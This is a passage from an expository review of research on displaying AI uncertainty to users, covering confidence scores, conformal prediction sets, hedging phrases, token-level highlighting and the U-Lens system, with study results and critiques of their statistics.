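Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that no amount of reading a model's text can reliably separate knowledge from plausible invention. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay concluded. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to give one if it doesn't. But a model that receives only the question gives each reply the same probability in both cases. If honesty means giving the right reply with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probabilities of the two replies must add up to at least 2(1 − ε). That is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so the model can't be honest in both cases.

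The proof is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Mason and Anand draw from it. It assumes the model would be identical whether or not the study exists, although a real study often leaves traces in the training data. If the model and the question are identical, the hidden states and entropy are too, so exposing them would not help. Only outside evidence would, such as a search for the study, which Mason and Anand list among the remedies.

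Their second theorem is closer to the practical problem. It assumes that the model can consult documents, while its supervisor sees only the text and has no practical way to check a plausible claim. True and false versions of the claim look the same to the supervisor and earn the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to treat them differently. The theorem does not apply if the supervisor can check even a few such claims.

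For the empirical test, they put 200 questions to four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had answers, and half were designed to provoke inventions. Stated confidence was worse than useless, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.36, while token entropy reached 0.757. They then used different signals to choose 30% of the answers for checking, and replaced the inventions they caught with a refusal:

| How answers were chosen for checking | Accuracy after checking 30% |
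|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% |
| Length of the reply | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, plus a look-up of cited sources | 91.8% |

Checking a random 30% would give about 83%, so the length of the reply, which anyone can see, already provides much of the gain. Text is less informative than entropy here, but still quite informative. Meyer and colleagues' results for newer models show that confidence is not inverted in every model.

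Entropy can also be low when a model doesn't know the answer. The models had lower entropy when they invented citations than when they recalled real ones, because the format of a citation is easy to produce. An "I don't know" answer has low entropy too, so the signal becomes less reliable as models learn to decline to answer.

### What a product could show

The safest label describes the property that the probe learned to detect. A chatbot could show "the model may not recognise this name" before it answers, and offer a search. An agent working through a long task could mark an earlier step for review. None of these signals can produce "confused between crow and rook" by itself, because a probe gives one number and no list of competing answers. To show that label, a designer would have to combine the probe with the output probabilities or with sampled answers.

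Developers also need to calibrate the probe's score on the product's own traffic before displaying it as a percentage. Each probe is specific to one network because its weights refer to particular positions in that network's hidden state. A new version of the model therefore needs a new probe, fitted on new labelled examples and given a new threshold.

These methods all require access to the hidden states, which a developer who runs an open model has. Someone who builds on a hosted chatbot usually gets only text, and Mason and Anand note that even the token probabilities that early services supplied are often unavailable for recent reasoning models. A company can run a probe on its own servers and send users only the label, with little extra computation. But users and outside auditors have to trust the company about what the label measures, unless it also publishes how often answers with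 each label were right.

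## Experiments with classifiers that show confidence, alternatives or reasons

Even an accurate signal may not help people make decisions. To test whether it does, researchers usually ask people to judge a series of cases with advice from a classifier. They randomly assign participants to groups that see different information. One group might see only the model's answer, another might also see a confidence score, and others might see the answer with a list of alternatives or an explanation. In several of these experiments, participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward, so the researchers can count how often people change their answers.

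The experiments measure comprehension, trust, reliance and the accuracy of the final decision. Comprehension is whether people can predict or explain what the model does. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale, and often measure reliance by the switch percentage, the share of disagreements with the model in which a person switches to its answer. A display can improve any one of these outcomes without changing the others.

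*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) shows how much trust and reliance can differ. Participants rated both after every decision. When they had switched to the model's answer, they rated their reliance 33% higher than at other times, but their trust only 5.5% higher. In 29% of the decisions where person and model agreed, people rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, so agreement is poor evidence that a person followed the model's advice.

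### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess from a profile whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many people in ten with each attribute earned more than that amount. After 20 practice profiles, everyone judged 40 more. Half the participants saw a model's confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people.

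The researchers drew equal numbers of profiles from five bands of model confidence, between 50% and 100%. This gave the participants more hard cases than a random draw would. The model was right on 75% of the sampled profiles, compared with 84% in its ordinary test. The participants' first answers were right 65% of the time.

Without confidence scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With the scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants couldn't see the model's answer and had to choose whether to let it decide. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance.

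The accuracy of the final decisions did not improve. The researchers attributed this to the same cases being hard for both people and the model. People seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain by switching to its answer, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

Suppose the model gets 55 of 100 low-confidence profiles right and a person gets 52. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 33 profiles, the model must be right on 18 and the person on 15. The person would do best to accept the model's answer every time, even though its confidence is low. In the experiment, people were less accurate than the model in every band of confidence. Switching to the model's answer less often when its confidence was low would therefore have led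 them to get a few more profiles wrong, unless they could tell which of their own answers were right.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status, the most important attribute, and told these participants that they had information the model lacked. However, this model was only one percentage point less accurate than the full one, so the extra attribute added little, and having it made no significant difference to final accuracy overall.

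In a follow-up experiment, people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction instead of the confidence score. They did not switch to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was higher, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw these charts, far too few to show that such explanations don't work.

### A larger experiment and a small gain

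Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find a gain in accuracy. They tested 445 people on three kinds of case: incomes from the same census, credit risks in Germany, and whether students would pass a course. One group had no advice, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of the model's uncertainty.

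Showing people the prediction raised their accuracy a lot, and adding the chart raised it a little more. The test statistics were 9.91 for the prediction and 2.36 for the chart. The groups were almost the same size, so the chart added roughly a quarter as much accuracy as the prediction. The p-value for the chart's effect was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. People's confidence in their own decisions also matched their accuracy best when they saw the chart. Response times did not differ significantly.

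In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared ways of showing uncertainty. They presented it as a single estimate or a whole distribution, and drew it as a needle on a scale or a dot plot. They had preregistered a prediction that the fuller versions would work better, but neither choice made a measurable difference. Every group saw some form of uncertainty, so this experiment did not retest whether showing uncertainty helps at all.

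The results of the two studies seem to conflict, and calibration is an obvious possible explanation. Marusich and colleagues emphasise the quality of their uncertainty estimates. For each case, they made 100 slightly altered copies, ran the model on them, and took the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities as the range of uncertainty. They then checked these estimates against the true answers, which a deployed system doesn't have.

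They report that a Brier score of about 0.25 separated the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, but this is weak evidence that the model was well calibrated. With two possible answers, a model is wrong exactly when it gives the right answer a probability below 0.5, which puts its Brier score for that case above 0.25. A badly calibrated model would therefore produce much the same pattern. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also checked their model and found that its probabilities matched the outcomes very well, so better calibration in the later study can't be the whole explanation.

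Sample size explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Marusich and colleagues had about 150 people in each group, while the 2020 study had 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without. If people varied as much in both studies, the same gain with groups of 36 would have given a test statistic of about 1.2, below the level of about 2 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. The smaller study would probably have missed a real effect of this size.

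The choice of cases may also matter. Showing confidence scores changed how often people switched to the model's answer mainly when confidence was above 80%, and only two of the five confidence bands in the 2020 study were that high. Marusich and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as usual, 88% for the census data, so their participants probably saw more confident predictions. They also showed the case and the advice together, so participants didn't have to give up an earlier answer to follow the advice.

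Human skill limited the gain in both studies. Of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty chart in the first Marusich experiment, seven were more accurate than the predictions they received. The other 95% would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Among those who saw predictions alone, two in 150 were more accurate than the model. Marusich and colleagues point out that the people and the model had the same information, so a person could add little.

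Participants in Papantonis and Belle's study could contribute more, because their own accuracy was close to the model's 75%. All 112 again judged whether someone in census data earned more than a threshold, which was raised to $100,000 for inflation. Final accuracy was significantly above 75% among those who saw a confidence score beside the prediction, but not among those who saw the prediction alone. Accuracy improved most when the person was unsure and the model was confident, and the advice made almost no difference in the reverse case. However, each group had only about 28 people, and a result significantly above 75% in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ.

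A doctor often has information that a model never receives, such as a patient's history. A confidence score could help a radiologist more than it helped these volunteers if it marked the scans on which the radiologist is right more often than the model. But a radiologist who finds the same scans hard as the model does would be in the same position as the volunteers guessing incomes. In Xu and colleagues' test, people could seldom correct a language model's mistakes, which suggests that useful differences between people and models can be scarce outside the census task too. Before adding a score, a hospital could measure how often its doctors are right when the model is wrong, and whether low confidence identifies those cases.

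### Prediction sets in place of one answer

Conformal prediction produces a list of candidates, called a prediction set, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a "confused between" label. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets in a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects in awkwardly angled photographs, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. They showed each photograph for less than a quarter of a second to make the task harder.

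A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a prediction set, a list that was short when the model was confident and longer when it wasn't. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

| Task | Possible answers | Model alone | Sets with the right answer | Average set size | Gain over no help (d) | Gain over top three (d) |
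|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are in units of d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread among participants. All six were statistically significant. The advantage over a fixed list can be modest in percentage points. On the emotions task, people shown prediction sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown the top three. Effects on speed were inconsistent, and the sets made people significantly faster only on the names task.

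The gains were largest when the set contained a single answer. Such a set amounts to a "confident" label, so much of the benefit came from cases where the model was not confused. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. They did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but they saw fewer single-answer sets.

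People with prediction sets were still less accurate than the model alone on emotions and names, but more accurate on objects. However, they tended to do worse with the sets than without help on batteries, blankets and a few other objects that the model recognised poorly.

Unlike that trial, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw one answer with a confidence score. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 possible labels. People saw no advice, the model's top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. The researchers made some photographs unfamiliar to the model by adding heavy blur, snow or frost.

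Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a prediction set, but it varied widely with the kind of image. On hard but undistorted photographs, sets averaging 8 labels gave an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 64.5% for ten answers and 55.6% for one, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy was only 52.8%. On distorted photographs that the model still recognised easily, prediction sets gave the lowest accuracy, 79.5%, compared with 89.6% for a single answer with its probability.

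The hard, distorted photographs show what happens when the advice is mostly wrong:

| Display | Right answer shown (sets of about 30) | People's accuracy | Right answer shown (sets of about 91) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| One answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten answers | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

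A single wrong answer made people less accurate than no advice, although they could see its probability and reject it. Prediction sets avoided this harm, and they nearly doubled accuracy for photographs with sets of about 30 labels. With about 91 labels, people did no better than they did alone. Users learn very little from a list that long except that the picture is unfamiliar, and a short message saying so would be much quicker to read.

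Coverage in the table is high partly because of the photographs selected. The researchers found coverage nearer 80% across other selections. The table also covers only ten photographs of each kind, so one unusual photograph could change a figure noticeably.

People were slightly more accurate with prediction sets but did not value them more highly for it. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for prediction sets, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.70 for one. All three averages were well above what the advice had earned them in bonuses, which was a dollar or less.

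### Choosing from the list or ignoring it

A designer can let users choose an answer outside the set or restrict them to it. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial were free to ignore the sets, and they seemed to do so sensibly. On the object task, the sets left out the right answer about 6% of the time, and people chose an answer outside them about 5% of the time, though these similar rates don't show that people went outside the sets in the cases where the right answer was missing.

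*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared two designs in a study where 2,751 people made 194,407 decisions about photographs. One design required people to choose an answer from the prediction set, while the other encouraged them to do so but also accepted other answers. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. If a set contains the right answer 94% of the time, choosing an answer outside it can help in at most 6% of cases. The result suggests that people often chose outside the set in the other 94%.

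Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also confirmed that people do better with a shorter list of answers, as long as it still contains the right one. A designer therefore has to balance the risk of leaving out the right answer against the difficulty of choosing from a longer list. Their algorithm finds the best balance by trying different list lengths with real users, without relying on a theory of how people choose.

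The forced choice harms some users even when it raises average accuracy. A birdwatcher might recognise a rook but face a list that offers only crow and jackdaw. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use the term counterfactual harm for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system. Under certain assumptions about how people choose, they can guarantee that this happens less often than a rate the designer sets. Using data from two studies of human decisions, they found that reducing this harm also reduces accuracy. A hospital might accept the lower accuracy, since a doctor who knew the right diagnosis but could not enter it would have good reason to stop using the system.

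Prediction sets can also help some groups of people more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that the natural remedy of making the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group increased the inequality in decisions, while making the sets equally long reduced it. The experiments on set size suggest that this is because longer sets are less useful, and if the model is worse at recognising one group, that group's sets must be longer to contain the right answer as often.

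Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that the value of prediction sets for human decisions is still elusive, because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision maker wants. The bird example shows part of the difficulty. A cut-off of 0.32 gives the list "crow, rook" both when the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.47 and when they are 0.64 and 0.33, but someone who wants only the most likely species would treat the two cases very differently. An ideal user with well-calibrated probabilities could always do at least as well as one with only the list. Real users are not ideal, so the list may still help them more, but none of these experiments compares a two-item list with the same list plus its probabilities.

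### Reasons for the confidence

A user who sees a low confidence score may want to know what lowered it. Le and colleagues provide a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case where the confidence would have been different. In one of their examples, a model predicts with 70% confidence that an employee will resign. The explanation might be that the confidence would have been 40% if the employee's daily pay had been 400 instead of 300.

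To find such a case, the method takes the original input x and a target confidence T, and searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

where U(x′) is the confidence in the altered case. The left-hand term keeps the change small. It weights each feature by how much that feature normally varies, so that a year of age and a dollar of pay don't count equally. The other term keeps the new confidence close to the target. Two conditions apply: the confidence must end up on the requested side of the target, and the predicted class must stay the same. Without the condition on the class, the search could return a case where the model changes its answer, which would explain the prediction and not the confidence.

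Their confidence score is the margin between the two class probabilities. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, an earlier version of the work, give the formula for two classes:

U = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability of one of the classes. In an example from that version, the model predicts that a divorced or widowed service worker earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 91.5%. Changing only the marital status to "married" lowers the confidence to 43.6%, and the prediction stays the same. Users could easily misread these figures. A margin of 43.6% means that the model gives its answer a probability of about 72%, so someone who took it for the chance of being right would think the answer more likely wrong than right.

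The 2023 study compared two ways of presenting the explanation. The example-based version lists the original case in a table beside one or two altered ones. The visual version graphs how confidence changes as one feature takes each of its possible values. A table can show changes to several features at once, whereas a graph makes it easier to see a trend or find the highest point.

Le and colleagues recruited 180 people, half for a task about incomes and half for one about employees who resign. They divided each half into three groups of 30: one with no explanation, one with tables and one with graphs. To test comprehension, they showed three cases with the same predicted class and asked which one the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored 0. Everyone answered ten of these questions, gave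 written reasons, and then rated their trust in the model.

Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension and trust on both tasks (p below 0.005). Comprehension did not differ significantly between tables and graphs. Graphs led to more trust in the model and more satisfaction than tables on the income task, but not on the resignation task.

The comprehension result was easier to achieve because the comparison group saw the cases and the predicted class but no confidence information, so its members could only guess or decline to answer. The other groups could often read the answer off the table or graph. For features with categories, such as occupation, about 90% or more of the right answers came with reasons that relied on the displayed examples and mentioned no general pattern. The result shows that people can use these explanations to compare confidence, but the study did not test whether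 they make better decisions as a result.

The written reasons show where people went wrong:

- When categories had numbers, such as job level 1, 2 or 3, people assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. This accounts for 39 of 41 coded errors about categories with tables on the resignation task, and 21 of 27 with graphs. On the income task, where categories had names, nobody made this mistake.
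- People reversed trends. On the income task, 23 of 24 coded errors about continuous features with tables were of this kind.
- Five people confused two occupations whose confidence scores were 93% and 91%.
- People with graphs often declined to answer when a question used a value beyond the ends of the graph.
- People with tables sometimes looked for the nearest example and missed the trend. One saw that a daily rate of 400 went with high confidence, and so chose 247 over 200 and 201. For this model, a lower rate meant higher confidence.

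Le and colleagues recommend naming categories instead of numbering them, using graphs for continuous features, and making those graphs cover every value a user might ask about. They used logistic regression, a simple model in which the underlying score changes steadily with each numerical feature. A neural network's confidence can rise, fall and rise again as a feature increases, so the people who refused to guess beyond the end of a graph were sensible, even though the test gave them no points for refusing.

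### Confidence and explanations together

One of Papantonis and Belle's groups saw the model's confidence, its accuracy for each kind of prediction, and charts showing which features mattered in that case and overall. This group understood the model far better than the other three. When asked which feature had mattered most for a particular person, 64.3% of them answered correctly, while nobody in the other groups did. The first group was also better at predicting the model's answers and at choosing which change to a profile would alter the prediction.

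Participants with the extra understanding made no better decisions than those who saw only a confidence score, and they were no better at spotting the model's errors in a separate test. When these participants and the model were both confident, the participants' accuracy fell significantly after they saw the advice. Papantonis and Belle suggest over-reliance or too much information as possible reasons.

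In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested two ways of handling uncertainty in explanations of a model's output. In one example, a model rates a wine and a chart shows how much each measurement contributed to the rating, but the measurements are imprecise. The first method was to show how far each contribution might vary. This improved people's understanding and trust, but it took them more time and did not improve their decisions. The second was to shrink the contributions of imprecise measurements and give more weight to the others, so that alcohol's contribution, for instance, fell from +2.5 to +1.3. This improved both trust and decisions. Some users may therefore do better when the system accounts for uncertainty in its calculation than when they have to do so themselves.

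The accuracy figures in Papantonis and Belle's study strongly affected behaviour and were probably misleading. The screen listed the model's accuracy as 91% when it predicted an income below $100,000 and 59% when it predicted one above. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw these figures without explanations switched to "below" in 89% of disagreements and to "above" in only 41%. People who saw only a confidence score switched to "below" in 60% and to "above" in 57%. There were too few disagreements for a reliable test, but the difference is large.

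According to the paper, however, the two figures are recalls. A recall of 59% means that the model identified 59% of the people who earned more than $100,000, not that 59% of its "above" predictions were right. Half the people in the trials earned more than that amount, so out of 200 of them, a model with these recalls would correctly label 91 of the 100 lower earners and 59 of the 100 higher earners, which matches its accuracy of 75%. Its "above" predictions would be right 59 times out of 68 (87%), and its "below" predictions 91 times out of 132 (69%). If the recalls hold for the cases people saw, people doubted the more reliable of the two predictions, as the screen encouraged them to do.

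## Experiments with language model answers

A classifier picks one item from a list, so a single confidence score can cover its whole answer, but a language model's reply may contain a dozen claims, some more doubtful than others. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A display could show either percentage, and users would need to know which one they were seeing.

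Designers also have more ways to show a reported state. They can put a number beside the reply, highlight the doubtful words, or include a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" in the text. Users can do more too, such as opening a linked source, searching the web or asking for changes. Several of these experiments therefore record what people check as well as what they accept.

### Hedges in the reply

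*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging phrases in a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw replies from a fictional search engine with a built-in language model. One of these groups saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…"), and one saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…"). Kim and colleagues added the hedges to randomly chosen replies, so they appeared on both right and wrong answers.

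People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often, and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they got more right because they relied less on wrong answers, though they still relied on some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising, because a randomly placed hedge carries no information about which answers are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a right answer lowers accuracy as much as rejecting a wrong one raises it, so if half the answers are wrong, simply disagreeing more often should not improve accuracy. The participants probably rejected wrong answers in particular, perhaps because the hedges prompted some of them to consult the linked sources.

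Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. Their own comparison is weak evidence for this, because the effects of the two phrases may not really differ. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) offers more direct evidence, with figures for how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening words | Reliance |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
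| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little. The larger ones matter to anyone who writes these phrases, since a designer might treat "pretty sure" (52%) and "pretty confident" (84%) as synonyms.

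"I'm not sure" was the most common hedge in the chat models' own replies, and it cut readers' reliance on the answers almost to zero. If a model uses it for answers that are right 40% of the time, readers who dismiss all of those answers lose many useful guesses.

Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, citing Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

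### What readers infer from an ordinary reply

Most replies carry no deliberate signal of confidence, so readers judge them by how they sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers do this. They took a model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, then had the model write an explanation of the answer. Each participant saw 40 questions with the explanations, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

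The AUROC shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short-answer trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities held useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers picked up very little of it. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the actual accuracy than the model's confidence was. On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the accuracy.

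Part of that overestimate comes from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected exam questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor AUROC, because a reader who expects too much of the model can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

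In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or absent). GPT-3.5's responses were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long, respectively. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the model's stated confidence, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when there was no explanation.

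When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it sometimes invented reasons for doubt. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, it correctly chose velocity, but added that the carts might be moving in different directions. Readers of the longer explanations may have reacted to the poor argument as well as to the hedging phrase.

Steyvers and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate what would happen if the phrases matched the model's confidence, keeping only the ratings where a reader had happened to see a matching phrase. Both gaps narrowed, so phrases that track the model's probabilities can give readers some of the missing information. However, no participant used a system whose phrases were reliable, and someone who did might learn to give them more attention.

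Matching the phrases to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the exam experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who correctly doubts the model's answer to a four-option question still has three others to choose from, whereas Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions leave only one.

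### A number beside the answer

An early test of numerical scores had a similar result. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. They then recruited 181 people, about 20 for each version of the display, to answer 60 multiple-choice exam questions with help from the small model Mistral 7B Instruct.

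When the confidence score came from the fine-tuned model, people agreed more often with high-confidence answers and less often with low-confidence ones. When the score was a random number, they mostly ignored it. Average accuracy was still about the same with all these scores. The scores seemed to help the weakest participants most, but 20 people per version is too few to establish that. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary.

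Participants also learned after each question whether the answer was right, so they could work out within a few questions whether to follow the score. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback and might trust a random score for much longer.

In their comments, participants described rules they had made up for using the confidence scores. One became very sceptical below 50%, another checked anything below 45%, and a third grew comfortable with anything above 40%. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a user who knows nothing about the topic would do much better by accepting an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 40%. One participant seemed to understand this, and relied on the model whatever its score when they had no idea themselves.

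### Scores for the whole reply, its steps or its words

A single number cannot show which part of a reply is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people, 48 in each of four groups, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini. Half the replies were wrong. Participants could open the links in a reply or use a search panel before answering. None had a medical job, and nearly all had a university degree.

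One group saw the replies without any uncertainty. The others saw the same replies with one of three displays:

- **Whole reply.** The model stated a single score, which appeared as a bar.
- **Reasoning steps.** The model divided its reply into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and gave each a score. These appeared as a diagram of linked boxes.
- **Single words.** Each word had a red background, darker for higher uncertainty. Users could move a slider to show only the most uncertain words.

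Each word's score was 1 minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. Nan and colleagues took the same kind of average over a whole reply.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answer right | Said they had used the model's answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 4.25 |
| Whole reply | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 74.3% | 3.96 |
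| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 4.16 |

Word marks made people agree with the model more often. Half the replies were wrong, so a warning should have made people agree less often. Over eight questions, the difference comes to nearly one extra agreement for every two people. Accuracy did not rise, so the extra agreements must have gone to right and wrong replies about equally. None of the small differences in accuracy between groups was statistically significant.

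The effect on agreement only just reached significance (p ≤ 0.05). Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with the control group on about ten outcomes, so one or two differences of this size could easily appear by chance. If the effect is real, it may be because readers who see a few red words conclude that the system has vetted the rest, which token probabilities cannot do. Some participants found the marks a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

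Participants who saw scores for reasoning steps checked outside sources less often than the control group. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and ran a web search on 25%, compared with 34%. Twelve of the 48 said afterwards that they had not verified the replies, compared with five who saw whole-reply scores and four who saw word marks. The participants who saw step scores seem to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence, although every score in it came from the model they were supposed to be checking.

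Based on an exploratory analysis, Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display also raised confidence in the model. Their main analysis does not support this, since average confidence in the model's replies did not differ significantly between the group shown the step scores (3.44) and the group shown no display (3.58).

The experiment cannot show how the level of detail affects users on its own, because each display also used a different method to compute uncertainty. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the other scores were numbers the model generated to describe its own uncertainty. The displays also looked different, and the diagram set out arguments for and against the claim, so a drop in checking could come mostly from those arguments rather than the scores. The researchers defend the mixture as realistic because products would use different methods for different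 levels, which is reasonable for choosing between whole designs.

Earlier experiments on highlighting were more encouraging. Kim and colleagues cite one on code completion and one on search as support for showing uncertainty, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select replies for the quality of their scores. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty did not match the quality of its answers and said they trusted the scores less because of it.

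### Telling people where to look

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for managing doubts in long replies. They began by watching 12 people read such replies and mark what seemed uncertain. The readers marked single dates, sentences, paragraphs and relations between claims, such as two dates that seemed to conflict. The readers wanted to see the worst doubts first, rather than all of them at once.

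U-Lens follows this pattern. It highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations, and ranks them in a side panel. For most of these, the rank comes from a small statistical model that estimates how likely a claim is to be factually supported. This small model uses signals recorded while the language model was writing. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a question to another model.

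Eighteen people used U-Lens for one reply and a simpler display for another. The simpler display used the same statistical model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The participants had to prepare the reply for a teammate, but could check only five statements.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
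| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences except the one in correct judgements were statistically significant. People found the task less demanding with U-Lens, and nearly all their checks went to statements with real errors. (The averages for checks are impossible for 18 people making whole numbers of checks, but fit 16 exactly, so two people's data may be missing from them.)

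These results show that U-Lens is better than plain sentence labels for this task, but not which part of it helps, because U-Lens adds ranking, finer targets, explanations and suggested actions all at once. Ranking may be the most important, since participants complained that the sentence labels marked too much text and left them to choose where to start.

The main risk is that users will overlook errors U-Lens doesn't mark. One participant said they would never verify an unmarked sentence, and six worried about reading in fragments or losing the overall sense of the reply. The experiment counted wasted checks but not errors left in the final text. A user limited to five checks can't find every error anyway, but a user with an hour might stop after checking only the marked sentences.

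The U-Lens cards give users reasons to check a claim, such as two sources that disagree or a place name that the model may have mixed up. Seventeen of the 18 participants said the cards helped them see what was in question. Explaining why the model gave its answer instead gives users reasons to accept it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations of the answer raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

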